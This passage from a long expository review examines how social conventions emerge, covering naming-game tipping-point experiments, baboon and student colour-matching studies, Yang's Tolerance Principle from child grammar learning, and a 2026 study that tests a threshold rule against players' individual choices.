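has a solution with *q* well below 1, where the group can come to rest. With a memory window of 12, this solution disappears when *c* reaches about 0.242.

The same equation gives a tipping point of about 11% for a window of 4 and about 39% for a window of 100, close to the results of Centola and colleagues' simulations. A minority can convert an agent only if it happens to fill most of the agent's memory, which is less likely when the memory is long. Even with very long memories, the tipping point stays below one half, because each conversion makes the next a little easier.

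Group size matters much less. The tipping point hardly changed in simulations of 20 to 100,000 agents. But chance makes it less sharp in groups of fewer than about 1,000, and only certain percentages are possible in a small group. In a group of 20, for instance, four committed members make 20% and five make 25%. The experiments also lasted 45 rounds on average, and in simulations of that length, minorities of 25% to 30% had not always finished converting the others. Results from ten small groups can therefore support a tipping point somewhere between 20% and 30%, but they can't show whether it is 24% or, say, 22%.

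The tipping point also depends on how much people gain from each name. If agents gain only half as much from matching on the old name as from matching on the new one, a minority of less than 10% is enough to overturn it. If they gain twice as much from the old name, a minority can still win, but it has to be larger. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to hold for social conventions in general. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) cites observations suggesting that much smaller groups may be enough outside the laboratory.

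### What the failed minorities tell us about the players

The minorities that failed reveal more about the rule individuals follow than those that succeeded, because several of the older rules predict that the failed minorities would have made much more progress.

Earlier simulations with agents like those in the minimal naming game had put the tipping point at about 10% of the population. Such agents are easy to convert because one that knows only the old name adds the new one the first time it hears it, and drops the old one the second time, unless a match on the old name comes in between. But with people, minorities of 17% to 21% failed. The model that was consistent with 95% of choices in 2015 therefore does not fit the later result, which is another reason to think that the 95% was too easy to achieve.

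Sampling and plain copying also fit the results poorly. Suppose that 20% of a group is committed to a new name and that ordinary players remember their last twelve encounters. After a dozen rounds, the new name makes up at least 20% of what the average player remembers. Samplers would therefore use it at least 20% of the time, as would players who copied the latest name they had seen. Each player who adopted it would then push the figure higher. In the failed groups, players used the new name 6% of the time on average. They mostly ignored a name they met in every fifth or sixth encounter, as a best replier would.

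However, this holds only for people who already had a convention. When the planted players began to push their name, everyone else had just spent many rounds agreeing on another. Someone who samples freely while names are still competing, then stops once one has clearly won, would resist a small minority just as firmly. Centola and colleagues' model also starts from agreement, so its success in predicting the tipping point isn't evidence of how the players reached agreement.

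Centola and colleagues checked the best-reply rule against individual choices. With a memory window of 9 to 13, the rule correctly predicted 80% of them, and they reported finding no alternative that did better. They did not give scores for the alternatives. Those scores matter because in a group that has settled on a name, a rule as crude as "type what you typed last time" would also be right most of the time.

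### Baboons and students match colours

Other researchers have used much smaller groups to find out what a learner needs to acquire a convention. Formaux, Paleressompoulle and colleagues (2021), in *The experimental emergence of convention in a non-human primate*, worked with Guinea baboons that could walk up to a pair of touch screens whenever they liked. Two baboons at a time saw the same two coloured squares, drawn from seven colours, and both got a reward if they chose the same one. The partners kept changing. Seven colours make 21 possible pairs, so the baboons needed something like a shared ranking, in which every baboon picks the higher-ranked colour of any two. Any of the 5,040 possible rankings would work equally well.

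The baboons settled on a convention in about three days, according to *Experiment gives rise to social conventions between baboons* (2021), an announcement from CNRS, the French research organisation behind the study. They chose pink over light blue, for example, and yellow over both. Their performance hardly dropped when the researchers put up a partition so that partners could no longer see each other, which suggests they didn't depend on watching and copying each other. The baboons also learned a new set of images with the partition in place from the start.

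Formaux and colleagues concluded that positive reinforcement is enough to produce a convention, without imitation. If the other baboons pick yellow over pink slightly more often than not, picking yellow is rewarded slightly more often too. Each baboon then drifts towards yellow, and yellow is rewarded more often still. A baboon doesn't need to know what its partner is thinking, or even that it has a partner. Like Shoham and Tennenholtz's artificial agents, the baboons have only two options, so each can learn as much from its own rewards as it could by watching its partner's choices.

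Still, the partition rules out only copying on the spot. A baboon could be counting up what has worked, giving more weight to recent trials, or following some other rule that produces the same ranking. AFP's *Baboons can reproduce social conventions* (2021) quotes Formaux as saying that the team did not know how the animals came to agree.

Mohan and Biro gave the same task to 80 students in 40 fixed pairs. They told half of the pairs at the start that a pair would score whenever both players chose the same colour. They told the other half only that the score depended on both players' choices. Within each half, some partners could see each other's screens and others could not. A pair counted as having a convention once both players chose the same colour, in line with their own established rankings, in more than 80% of a sustained run of trials.

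In the first session of 294 trials, 19 of the 40 pairs got that far, about equally many with and without the fuller instructions. Of these, the pairs who knew the aim took an average of 151 trials to get there, while those who did not took 70. Mohan and Biro had expected the reverse. They suggest that the better-informed players watched and modelled their partners too closely, so that both kept adjusting at once and overshot. Boutilier's two robots have the same problem when each moves to where the other has just been. A player who only tracks which colours tend to be rewarded changes more slowly, so the partner has steadier behaviour to learn from.

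This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The averages come from only nine and ten pairs, and they leave out the pairs that never formed a convention. Mohan and Biro also asked the players to describe their strategies, and the players given fuller instructions did not report more elaborate reasoning about their partners.

Their experiment separates copying from learning. After the first session, pairs who had been able to see each other's screens no longer could. Nine of these pairs had seemed to share a ranking, but in three of them it collapsed. Apparently one player had been following a ranking while the other copied each choice without learning the ranking. So a pair can match almost perfectly when only one player knows the convention, and a researcher who measures only how often they match will miss this.

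Weeks or months later, 21 of the students who had formed a convention came back to play with newcomers. Thirteen of these new pairs also formed a convention, after an average of 121 trials, compared with about 175 for pairs of beginners under the same conditions. The experienced players passed on a way of solving the problem but not their old ranking, which only two of the 21 could still recall with any accuracy.

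### When players can react to each other

In all the naming experiments, players chose without seeing what their partner was about to do. Ana, however, can often tell from Ben's face whether he is about to greet her. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, tested how much such cues matter.

The researchers recruited 284 pairs of people online. Each player had a marker on the screen that moved towards one of two targets. One target was worth 1 cent, and the other was worth 2 cents for some pairs and 4 cents for the rest. If the players went to different targets, each got the money for theirs; otherwise, neither got anything. Both players would rather have the better target, so this is not a pure coordination game, but it has conventional solutions. The players can take turns, for instance, or one can always go to the top target and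 the other to the bottom, since the software chose at random in each round which was worth more. Some pairs had to commit to a target before their markers moved, while others could change course on the way.

Players who could change course collided less and earned about 84% of the money available, compared with about 70% for those who had to commit in advance. Whether they also formed a stable convention depended on the stakes. When the two payoffs were 1 and 2 cents, their behaviour from one round to the next was less predictable than that of pairs who had to commit in advance, but when the payoffs were 1 and 4 cents, it was more predictable. Players at the higher stakes at first took longer to give way than those at the lower stakes, but in later rounds they gave way sooner, as if they had worked out whose turn it was.

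Hawkins and Goldstone conclude that people who can react to each other don't form a convention when little is at stake, because they can sort things out on the spot each time. When clashes matter more, they have a reason to agree on something lasting. None of the rules theorists had proposed for the naming game covers this, because all of them assume that players choose without seeing what the others are doing. However, the players in this experiment kept the same partner throughout. Taking turns depends on remembering what happened last time with that person, so it would be of little use to Ana among neighbours she has never met.

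### Which rule was each person following?

By 2018, there were two figures for how well a rule described people's choices in the naming game, 95% for the minimal naming game and 80% for best reply. They are not directly comparable. The 95% is the share of choices that were among the names the model allowed, of which there may be many early in a game, while the 80% is the share that matched the exact name the rule predicted. Best reply could therefore be the better account despite its lower score.

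Both figures also pool all players' choices. If some players were best repliers and others were samplers, the pooled score could make one rule seem to describe everyone fairly well when it described only some of them well. The same would happen if each player changed rules during a game. Such a change would be hard to see in an average over all rounds, because it would affect only the rounds in which several names were still competing, and most mixed groups were past that point in about twenty rounds.

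Settling the question requires comparing how well several rules predict a player's next choice when each is given exactly what that player had seen up to that round. The 2026 study made this comparison using records from these experiments, and one of the rules it tested came from research on how children learn grammar.

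## A threshold from research on how children learn grammar

A child learning English hears "walked" and "played", but also "went" and "ran". At some point she starts adding "-ed" to verbs whose past tense she has never heard, although many of the most common verbs break the pattern. Charles Yang, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a formula called the Tolerance Principle for how many exceptions a child can meet and still treat such a pattern as a rule. The threshold in the 2026 study of conventions comes from this formula.

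### Why a majority is not enough

Children's mistakes show which patterns they treat as rules. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children an invented creature, a "wug", and asked for the plural. They said "wugs", and they turned the invented verb "rick" into "ricked". But only one of the 86 children turned "gling" into "glang", even though "sang" and "rang" follow that pattern (Belth, Payne and colleagues, 2021, *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*). Studies of everyday speech have found the same difference. Mistaken regular forms, such as "goed", make up 8% to 10% of children's past tenses, while mistaken irregular forms, such as "bote" for "bit", make up about 0.2%.

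These mistakes may start late. Researchers recorded a boy known as Adam from the age of two years and three months. He got the past tense of every irregular verb right until two years and eleven months, when he asked "What dat feeled like?" He is unlikely to have heard "feeled" from an adult, so Yang (2018), in *Three Equations*, takes the question as a sign that "add -ed" had become a rule for him.

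Yang thinks evidence from several languages counts against the idea that children adopt whichever pattern covers the most words. About 85% of English words have their stress on the first syllable, but in his view English speakers do not have a rule that puts it there. In German, the plural ending "-s" covers fewer than 3% of the nouns that children often hear, yet Germans readily add it to new nouns. And many English speakers are not happy with any past participle for "stride". If people always followed the most common pattern, they would say "strided" without hesitation.

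In Yang's analogy, if you found ten new species on a remote island and eight of them glowed in the dark, you would reasonably expect the eleventh to glow as well. If only two glowed, you would just remember which two. The Tolerance Principle is meant to identify the point between two and eight at which people switch from remembering individual cases to expecting a general pattern.

### Deriving the threshold from search time

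Linguists have long assumed that exceptions take precedence over rules, an idea they call the Elsewhere Condition. Before adding "-ed" to a verb, a speaker has to make sure that the verb isn't irregular. Yang supposes that she does this by going through the irregular verbs one at a time, starting with the most frequent, and applies the rule only when she reaches the end of the list. She therefore has to go through all the exceptions before forming the past tense of any regular verb. She could instead list every verb with its past tense, again in order of frequency, and do without a rule. Yang proposes that learners adopt whichever arrangement gives the shorter average search.

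Let *N* be the number of words to which the rule could apply and *e* the number of exceptions, and let each entry on a list take one step to check. In Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Assume Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The probability that a speaker needs the word of rank *r* is then 1/(*rH*ₙ), where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*.
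2. Without a rule, reaching the word of rank *r* takes *r* steps. Multiplied by its probability, this comes to 1/*H*ₙ for every word, so the average search over *N* words takes *N*/*H*ₙ steps.
3. With a rule, the same reasoning gives an average of *e*/*H*ₑ steps for an exception. Each regular word takes *e* steps. If exceptions are neither more nor less common than other words, the speaker needs one with probability *e*/*N*, so the overall average is (*e*/*N*)(*e*/*H*ₑ) + (1 − *e*/*N*)*e*.
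4. The rule is worth having as long as this average is below *N*/*H*ₙ.

For 100 words, listing every word takes 19.3 steps on average. A rule takes 9.3 steps with 10 exceptions and 23.3 with 30. The list and the rule are equally fast at just over 23 exceptions.

To get a simpler formula, Yang replaces *H*ₙ with the natural logarithm, ln *N*, which grows at the same rate. With *x* for the proportion of exceptions, *e*/*N*, the two averages are equal when

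*x*²/(ln *N* + ln *x*) + (1 − *x*)*x* = 1/ln *N*.

If *x* is 1/ln *N*, the two sides differ by only about 1/(ln *N*)², which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. An informal argument leads to the same result. When exceptions are few, nearly all the time spent using a rule comes from the *e*-step wait for regular words, while listing everything takes about *N*/ln *N* steps, so the two times are equal when *e* is near *N*/ln *N*. Under the resulting Tolerance Principle, learners extend a rule to new words if and only if *e* ≤ *N*/ln *N*.

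| Words (*N*) | *N*/ln *N* | Most exceptions | Fewest regular words | Most exceptions without the simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.11 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 4.10 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 16 | 5.77 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 100 | 21.71 | 21 | 79 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 144.76 | 144 | 856 | 152 |

A rule that covers few words can have a larger share of exceptions than a rule that covers many. Exceptions can make up only 14% of 1,000 words but 60% of five, so two regular words out of five are enough for a rule even though they are a minority. Yang thinks this gives young children an advantage, since even the most fortunate three-year-olds know only slightly more than 1,000 words of all kinds.

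Alves (2022), in *Deriving Dynamical Systems for Language Based on the Tolerance Principle*, notes that the formula should in theory be only an approximate guide, and only for large *N*. Its accuracy is partly luck, because the errors from two approximations partly cancel. For 100 words, using logarithms raises the break-even point from 23.2 exceptions to 26.7, and setting *x* to 1/ln *N* then lowers it to 21.7.

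### Counting words, not repetitions

*N* and *e* are counts of distinct words (types), not of how often each word occurs (tokens). Hearing "talked" a thousand times teaches a child no more about other verbs than hearing it a few times, so a rule needs support from many different verbs.

This helps to explain why Adam's rule appeared late. In five million words of speech to children, Yang found 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. That is below the threshold of 147, so "add -ed" passes. But among the 200 most common of these verbs, 76 were irregular, and the threshold is only 37. A child who knows just the common verbs should memorize "walked" in the same way as "went", and discover the rule only after learning enough of the rarer verbs, most of which are regular. The rule that would produce "glang" fails for the same reason. The speech to children contained eight verbs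 ending in "-ing", of which "ring", "sing" and "spring" change to "-ang". The other five, such as "bring" and "swing", are exceptions, which is more than the threshold of 3.8 for eight verbs.

Learners can also lose a rule as they learn more words. Young children say things like "I said her no", on the pattern of "I gave her a book". Yang listed verbs for causing someone to have something, in order of frequency. Of the 40 most frequent, 30 fit this pattern and 10 do not, which is just within the threshold of 10.8. Of the 50 most frequent, 34 fit and 16 do not, which is over the threshold of 12.8. Children should therefore overuse the pattern at first and later stop, as they do.

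If no pattern passes, Yang proposes that the learner divides the words into smaller groups and tries again. No German plural ending covers enough nouns to be a rule for all of them, but several pass once the nouns are sorted by gender and final sound, with "-s" as the ending for everything else. Belth and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such divisions. Trained on samples of speech to children, the program learned the English plural "-s" and the verb ending "-ing" from the first 50 words, and "-ed" by about 500. English-speaking children learn the three endings in a similar order.

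The freedom to divide words into groups makes the principle harder to refute, because a linguist who is unhappy with one *N* can look for another. Yang accepts that each division needs independent support, such as the evidence in the German case that children know the genders of nouns before they master the plurals. Replying to a critic, Yang (2023) also denies ever holding that frequency alone determines which rules people extend. The learner must first have a plausible rule in mind, and the principle only tests whether there is enough evidence for it.

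It isn't always obvious which words belong in *N*, either. The linguist Adele Goldberg objected that nobody could learn the prefix in "pre-Watergate" if every noun that never occurs with "pre-" counted as an exception. Yang replied that a child who learns a word need not consider every possible use of it, so a verb counts towards "add -ed" only once she has heard it in the past tense. But for the verbs of giving, Yang counts a verb against the pattern just because the learner has never heard it used that way. The formula has no adjustable numbers, but researchers must make choices like these before they can apply it.

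In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) test the principle on a small neural network and point out that Yang does not restrict it to language. In the 2026 study of conventions, *N* is the number of remembered encounters, so the same name can count many times, which is closer to counting tokens than types.

### Nine nonsense nouns

Researchers studying natural speech have to estimate which words a child knows, but with an invented language they can control everything the learner hears. In *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (2016), Schuler, Yang and Newport taught a language with nine nouns to 15 children, most aged five to eight, and 20 adults. Learners saw pictures of one or more objects, heard a sentence about them and repeated it. In one version of the language, five nouns formed the plural with "ka" and the other four each had their own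 ending. In the other, three nouns took "ka" and six were exceptions. The threshold for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions, so learners should form a rule only in the first version.

The learners then had to give plurals for six new nouns. Children who had learned the version with four exceptions used "ka" 91.7% of the time, and six of the seven used it every time. Those who had learned the version with six exceptions used it 16.9% of the time, and only one of the eight used it every time. The others mostly left the noun without an ending or picked one of the endings they had heard, apparently at random.

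Schuler and colleagues made the "ka" nouns the most frequent, so "ka" appeared in 75% of the plural sentences in the first version and 58.3% in the second. The children used "ka" more often than that in the first version and much less often in the second, so they weren't simply repeating what they had heard most. The adults came closer to the frequencies they had heard, using "ka" 65.0% and 51.7% of the time. The difference between the two groups of adults was not statistically significant.

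The result fits the Tolerance Principle, but it fits a simpler rule equally well. Five of nine nouns are a majority and three are not, so children who generalized any pattern covering more than half of the nouns would have done the same. To distinguish the two rules, an experiment needs a pattern that covers most of the nouns but has more exceptions than the Tolerance Principle allows.

### Infants and Russian word order

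Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, tested such a pattern on 48 infants aged 14 months, none of whom were learning Russian. Each infant heard 16 short Russian sentences four times while playing with toys. Each regular sentence was followed by the same three words in a new order, while the exceptions had no reordered version. The new order swapped the first two words for half of the infants and the last two for the other half. One group heard 11 regular sentences and 5 exceptions, and the other heard 10 and 6. The threshold for 16 sentences is 5.77 exceptions, so only the first group was below it, although regular sentences were the majority in both.

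In the test, the infants heard two new sentences, one reordered in the way they had heard before and one in the other way. Infants who have learned a pattern tend to look longer at a screen when they hear something that breaks it. Shi and Emond compared the results with those of three earlier conditions, which Koulaguina and Shi had run with the same task and reported in 2013 and 2019.

| Regular sentences | Exceptions | Threshold | Extra looking time for the unfamiliar order |
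|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 4.3 | 1.87 seconds |
| 8 of 10 | 2 | 4.3 | 1.64 seconds |
| 11 of 16 | 5 | 5.8 | 2.30 seconds |
| 10 of 16 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.54 seconds |
| 8 of 16 | 8 | 5.8 | −0.47 seconds |

The infants in the first three conditions seem to have learned the pattern, and those in the last two showed no clear sign of it. Koulaguina and Shi's 2019 results also show that the number of regular sentences alone does not explain learning, because infants who heard eight regular sentences learned the pattern when there were two exceptions but not when there were eight exceptions.

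The evidence for a threshold between five and six exceptions is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between Shi and Emond's two groups was barely significant (*p* = 0.04), in a test for a difference only in the predicted direction. By their other measure, the data were about twice as likely if the first group had learned better as they were if the groups did not differ, which is weak evidence. Across all five conditions, a single step at the predicted place accounted for about 7% of the variation between infants, and a steady increase for about 3%, so both left most of it unexplained.

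The results also fit any fixed cut-off between 62.5% and 68.75% regular, such as two thirds. An older experiment by Gómez and Lakusta, which Shi and Emond cite, fits a two-thirds cut-off too. In it, 12-month-olds learned a pattern with 4 exceptions among 24 items but not one with 8 exceptions, which left exactly two thirds regular (the Tolerance Principle's threshold for 24 items is 7.55). Infants who required a pattern to cover more than two thirds of what they heard would have behaved the same way in all these experiments. But they would not have generalized from five nouns out of nine, whereas Schuler and colleagues' children did. The case for a proportion that changes with *N* therefore depends on comparing infants who only had to listen with school-age children who had to speak.

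### Does anyone search a list?

Yang's derivation assumes that people search a list one item at a time, and several critics rejected this assumption. In 2018, the linguist Vsevolod Kapatsinski and, in a separate comment, Eva Wittenberg and Ray Jackendoff argued that the brain works in parallel and doesn't need such a search. Yang answered that a parallel brain can still do things in sequence, such as reciting the digits of pi. In data on how quickly people recognize almost 40,000 words, a word's rank predicted the time better than its raw frequency did, as expected if people search a ranked list. This gives some support for ranking, but a parallel system could also respond faster to higher-ranked words.

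A more damaging objection, from *Intolerant Data* (Ma, Chodorow and Valian, 2022), is that the time a rule saves depends on which words are the exceptions, not only on how many there are. The objection is sound, although the paper's own calculations get the direction of the effect wrong because the probabilities don't add up to 1. Suppose that every exception is more common than every regular word. The exceptions then have the same places at the top of the list with or without a rule. A regular word waits for *e* entries with a rule and at least *e* + 1 without one, so the rule always saves time, even if only three words in a hundred follow it. If the regular words are instead the most common, the rule moves them down from the top of the list, and a rule for 100 words can have at most 19 exceptions.

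The children who learned "ka" from five of nine nouns had heard those five most often. If the nouns' frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the rule would take the children 3.7 steps on average and a plain list 3.2, so by the logic of the derivation they should have memorized all nine, as Yang acknowledges.

The infants' behaviour agrees with *N*/ln *N* but not with the reasoning that led to it. They heard all their sentences equally often, so the order of the list makes no difference. The exceptions can then come first, and a rule saves time however many exceptions there are. By that reasoning, both of Shi and Emond's groups should have learned the pattern. Even if the sentences had followed Zipf's law, the full comparison of search times would have narrowly allowed six exceptions out of 16, with an average search of 4.67 steps with the rule and 4.73 without it.

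Yang calls the formula's success puzzling and writes that "an idealized model of the reality does better than reality itself". Nobody knows how the brain would carry out this calculation. Yang doubts that children keep exact counts and suggests that they track only the relative sizes of *N* and *e*. The formula *N*/ln *N* has predicted several results well, but the explanation in terms of search time seems unproven.

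Ma and colleagues also checked the formula against recordings of eight children, counting the verbs that each had used by the time of the first mistake like "feeled". By then the child must have had the rule, so the number of irregular verbs should have been within the threshold. This was true of only one child, Peter, who had used 67 irregular verbs out of 424, against a threshold of 70. By their count, Adam had used 62 out of 306, against a threshold of 53, and Eve had used 36 out of 93, against a threshold of 20.

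Yang had explained such gaps by saying that recordings miss many of the rarer verbs, which are mostly regular. Ma and colleagues agree that the recordings may cover only a small part of what the children knew. Adam would have needed about 60 more regular verbs than he was recorded using, which is easy to believe. Eve would have needed 96 more, which exceeds the number of all the verbs recorded for her. That is also possible, because her figures come from only five transcripts. But if missing verbs can explain a failure this large, these recordings aren't much of a test.

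### Gradual learning and adults who match probabilities

According to the Tolerance Principle, a learner either has a rule or doesn't, and repetition makes no difference. Many experiments with adults suggest otherwise. Kapatsinski taught adults an artificial language and found that, on average, they extended its patterns to new words to varying degrees. According to Friedman and colleagues, Jarosz and colleagues reported in 2025 that what adults learned depended on both the number of different examples (types) and the total number of times they occurred (tokens). Infants may be different, since Koulaguina and Shi found in 2019 that types, not tokens, affected what they learned.

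*Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* reports another experiment whose results went against the principle. One group learned eight words, four with each of two endings. Neither ending should have become a rule, because each had four exceptions and the threshold for eight words is 3.8. A second group learned twelve words, eight with one ending and four with another. The more common ending should have become a rule, because its four exceptions were below the threshold of 4.8.

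Yang replied to Kapatsinski that adults approach artificial languages differently from children, and that children's mistakes in many languages show a sharp division between rules and exceptions. An average, like the pooled scores from the naming games, can hide differences between people, since half of a group might always use an ending and the other half never. Schuler and colleagues avoided this problem for the children by counting how many used "ka" every time, but they reported only averages for the adults. Those averages match the frequencies the adults had heard, but can't show whether each adult was matching them.

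Probability matching means choosing options about as often as one has encountered them. The sampling rule predicts that players of a naming game will do this. Researchers have often seen adults do it when the same noun in a language sometimes takes one ending and sometimes another. Children tend to stick to one ending. *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2022) describes this tendency in deaf children whose parents learned American Sign Language late and use it inconsistently. The children sign more consistently than their parents. In experiments, this tendency was stronger in five- and six-year-olds than in seven- and eight-year-olds.

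With inconsistent languages, however, children usually settle on the form they have heard most often. They did not do this with the nine nouns. In the version with six exceptions, they rarely used "ka", even though it was by far the most frequent ending. Schuler and colleagues think this is because each noun always took the same ending, so the children could count how many nouns followed the pattern. A naming game is more like an inconsistent language, because players hear several names for a single face.

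Schuler and colleagues considered three explanations for the adults' behaviour. The Tolerance Principle may apply only to children. Adults may also be sensitive to the threshold, but their speech may show it less sharply. Or adults may match probabilities only when there is little to keep track of, and look for a rule when there is more. To support the last explanation, the researchers cite earlier work in which adults behaved more like children once an inconsistent language became large and complicated.

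Yang believes that the principle holds at every age. Adults learning English as a second language overuse the pattern in "I gave her a book" and later stop, much as children do. Native speakers also keep learning word-formation rules well into their school years. This shows that older learners can acquire rules with exceptions, but not how many exceptions it takes for them to give up a rule. The people who play naming games online are adults with only a few names to remember, and adults seem most likely to match probabilities under those conditions.

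## The 2026 test of a threshold rule on people's choices

Douglas Guilbeault was a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania when he and his friend Spencer Caplan took a seminar with Charles Yang. According to Levitt, the three began to wonder whether adults learn social rules much as children learn grammar. Guilbeault belonged to the university's Network Dynamics Group (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Douglas R. Guilbeault*), which had published the data from the 2018 naming experiments. Yang told Penn Today that, because of his study of language, the usual accounts of how people make such choices, imitation and best reply, had never seemed quite right to him.

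In *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions* (PNAS, April 2026), Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang argue that people learn a convention in two stages. At first they choose somewhat randomly among the options they have encountered. Once they have enough evidence for one option, they settle on it. The Tolerance Principle specifies how much evidence is enough.

### From verbs to encounters

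In grammar, *N* is the number of words a rule could apply to. For the naming game, the researchers used the number of encounters a player remembers, and counted any remembered encounter with a different name as an exception. With a memory window of 12, *N*/ln *N* is 12/2.485, or 4.83, so a name can have at most four exceptions and must appear in at least eight of the twelve remembered encounters.

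The window of 12 comes from Centola and colleagues, who called it a lower bound. Since they picked it to suit best reply, it doesn't give the threshold rule a built-in advantage.

A player who follows the threshold rule does this in every round:

1. Recall the names that the last 12 partners proposed.
2. If one name fills at least eight of the 12 slots, propose it.
3. Otherwise pick one of the slots at random and propose the name in it.
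4. After the round, add the partner's name to memory and drop the oldest one.

Ben remembers six Marys, four Annas and two Sues. Mary is the most common name but has six exceptions, so he samples and says Mary only half the time. Suppose some rounds later he remembers eight Marys, three Annas and one Sue. Mary now has four exceptions, and he says Mary every time. With seven Marys he would have said it only 58% of the time, so a single encounter can raise the rate to 100%.

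| Marys among the last 12 names (the rest all Anna) | Sampling | Threshold rule | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% (a tie) |
| 7 | 58% | 58% | 100% |
| 8 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People who have committed to a habit may start sampling again if they keep meeting a rival to it, according to OKDiario's *Psychology suggests that people do not adopt an office habit* (2026). Ben does so as soon as a fifth exception enters his memory.

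The rule must also cover newcomers, whose memories aren't full yet. If all eight memory slots must be filled first, nobody can commit before the eighth encounter. Ana has passed seven neighbours, of whom five greeted her and two did not, so she would still be sampling. But if *N* is the number of encounters so far, the threshold for seven is 3.6 exceptions. Ana has seen only two, so she would already greet everyone.

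### How a group of threshold followers reaches agreement

Commitment enlarges a name's lead. Suppose that only Mary and Anna are left in a large group, and 60% of the names players hear are Mary. By the binomial formula, about 44% of the players will have at least eight Marys among their last twelve names and will say only Mary. About 6% will have committed to Anna, and the other half will be sampling. As a result, 70% of the group's next proposals will be Mary. Once everyone's memory consists of rounds with that share, the figure rises to 87%, and soon afterwards nearly everybody has committed. A group that only sampled would have stayed at 60%, while a group of best repliers would have reached 75% in the first step.

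The rule also produces a slow start. When a name makes up 30% of what players hear, only about 1% of them have it in at least eight slots. At 50% the figure is 19%, and at 70% it is 72%. Early in a game, when dozens of names are in circulation, hardly anyone can commit. A name has to become fairly popular by chance before commitment helps it, and after that it takes over quickly.

This fits the general course of the experiments, in which players failed to match for several rounds before one name spread through the group. Penn Today reports that groups of every size agreed within about 30 rounds, and that the Tolerance Principle predicted this. But best repliers and agents in the minimal naming game also produce a slow start and a sudden finish, so the evidence for the threshold rule has to come from individual choices.

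### Whether an encounter can stand in for a word

The Tolerance Principle is meant to count each word only once, but in the naming game, hearing "Mary" eight times counts as eight examples.

Yang defines the principle for a rule over a set of "items", which need not be words. In the naming game, the candidate rule is something like "people here call this face Mary", and the items are people, or occasions on which somebody names the face. The names Mary, Anna and Sue are the competing patterns, like "-ed" and a vowel change, so it would make no sense to count them as the items. On this view, eight Marys are like eight different verbs that all take "-ed".

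The comparison works best when each encounter is with somebody new. If a player in a mixed group of 24 meets 12 partners at random, about 9.5 of them on average will be different people. In a group of 96 the figure is 11.3, so counting encounters is nearly the same as counting people. In the ring networks of 2015, each player had only four partners and met them repeatedly, so twelve encounters would be twelve items if the rule counts encounters but four if it counts people. With four items the threshold is 2.9 exceptions, so two partners out of four would be enough to settle on a name, and two different names could meet the threshold at the same time. However, the players did not know whom they had just met, so they could hardly have counted people.

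The number the formula gives carries over from grammar, but Yang's explanation for it does not. He derived the formula from the time it takes to search a list of words, some of which are much more frequent than others. Ben has no such list. Each encounter he remembers happened only once, and meeting exceptions does not make him slower to say "Mary".

The paper's abstract is consistent with this modest reading. In it, Guilbeault and colleagues write that they "effectively estimate" a mental threshold with the Tolerance Principle, which is a claim about where the threshold lies. They also conclude that a simple threshold underlies learning "from grammatical rules to behavioral conventions". Guilbeault went further, suggesting to Levitt that the principle might be "something really fundamental about how we understand each other". If so, researchers still have to explain why a formula about searching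 for words would also apply to how people judge each other's habits.

### Predicting the next choice

According to *How People Learn Social Norms*, an unsigned summary of the study, the researchers compared the rules using the 2015 groups of 24, 48 and 96 players that had settled on a single name, 264 people in all. They reconstructed what each player had seen before each round, then predicted the player's next choice with the threshold rule, best reply, sampling and imitation, which here meant repeating the latest name that had produced a match.

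The same summary gives these scores for the rounds in which players already had a full memory:

| Rule | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 87.9% |
| Imitation | 81.1% |
| Best reply | 75.2% |

Two signed or institutional accounts support the first figure. OKDiario reports nearly 88% and adds that the threshold rule also beat sampling. Penn Today reports "nearly 9 times out of 10".

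Penn Today also gives about 8 out of 10 for imitation, which agrees with the table, but it gives roughly 6 out of 10 for best reply, which does not. The most likely explanation is that the 6 out of 10 covers the whole game. *How People Learn Social Norms* reports that best reply was right only about 31% of the time early on, before any convention had formed. In a game of 30 rounds, 12 rounds at 31% and 18 at 75.2% average 57.5%. The 6 out of 10 could instead come from rounds where the leading name filled 48% of a player's memory. Players chose the leading name about 61% of the time in those rounds, and best reply always predicts that name, so it was also right about 61% of the time. Under either explanation, 75.2% is the figure to compare with 87.9%.

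Imitation predicted players' choices better than best reply by about six percentage points. Both rules predict a single name, and they agree whenever the latest successful name is also the most common one. The gap must therefore come from rounds in which they differ, as they did for Ben when he had just matched on Anna but remembered more Marys. In such rounds, players apparently chose the recently successful name more often than the most common one. This seems to conflict with the results of Centola and colleagues, who had found no rule that did better than best reply, although their 80% came from groups whose members mostly knew the convention already.

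### A problem with counting correct predictions

The threshold rule's 12.7-point advantage over best reply is harder to interpret. Once a name fills eight slots, the two rules predict the same choice. Before that, the threshold rule samples, while best reply picks the leading name. The whole advantage must therefore come from rounds in which no name had yet reached the threshold.

Yet sampling is a poor way to predict a person's next choice, even if that person chooses by sampling. If Ben samples from a memory of six Marys, four Annas and two Sues, an observer who always guesses Mary will be right half the time, but one who samples from the same memory will be right only 39% of the time. Best reply therefore predicts Ben's choices better than sampling does, even though Ben is sampling.

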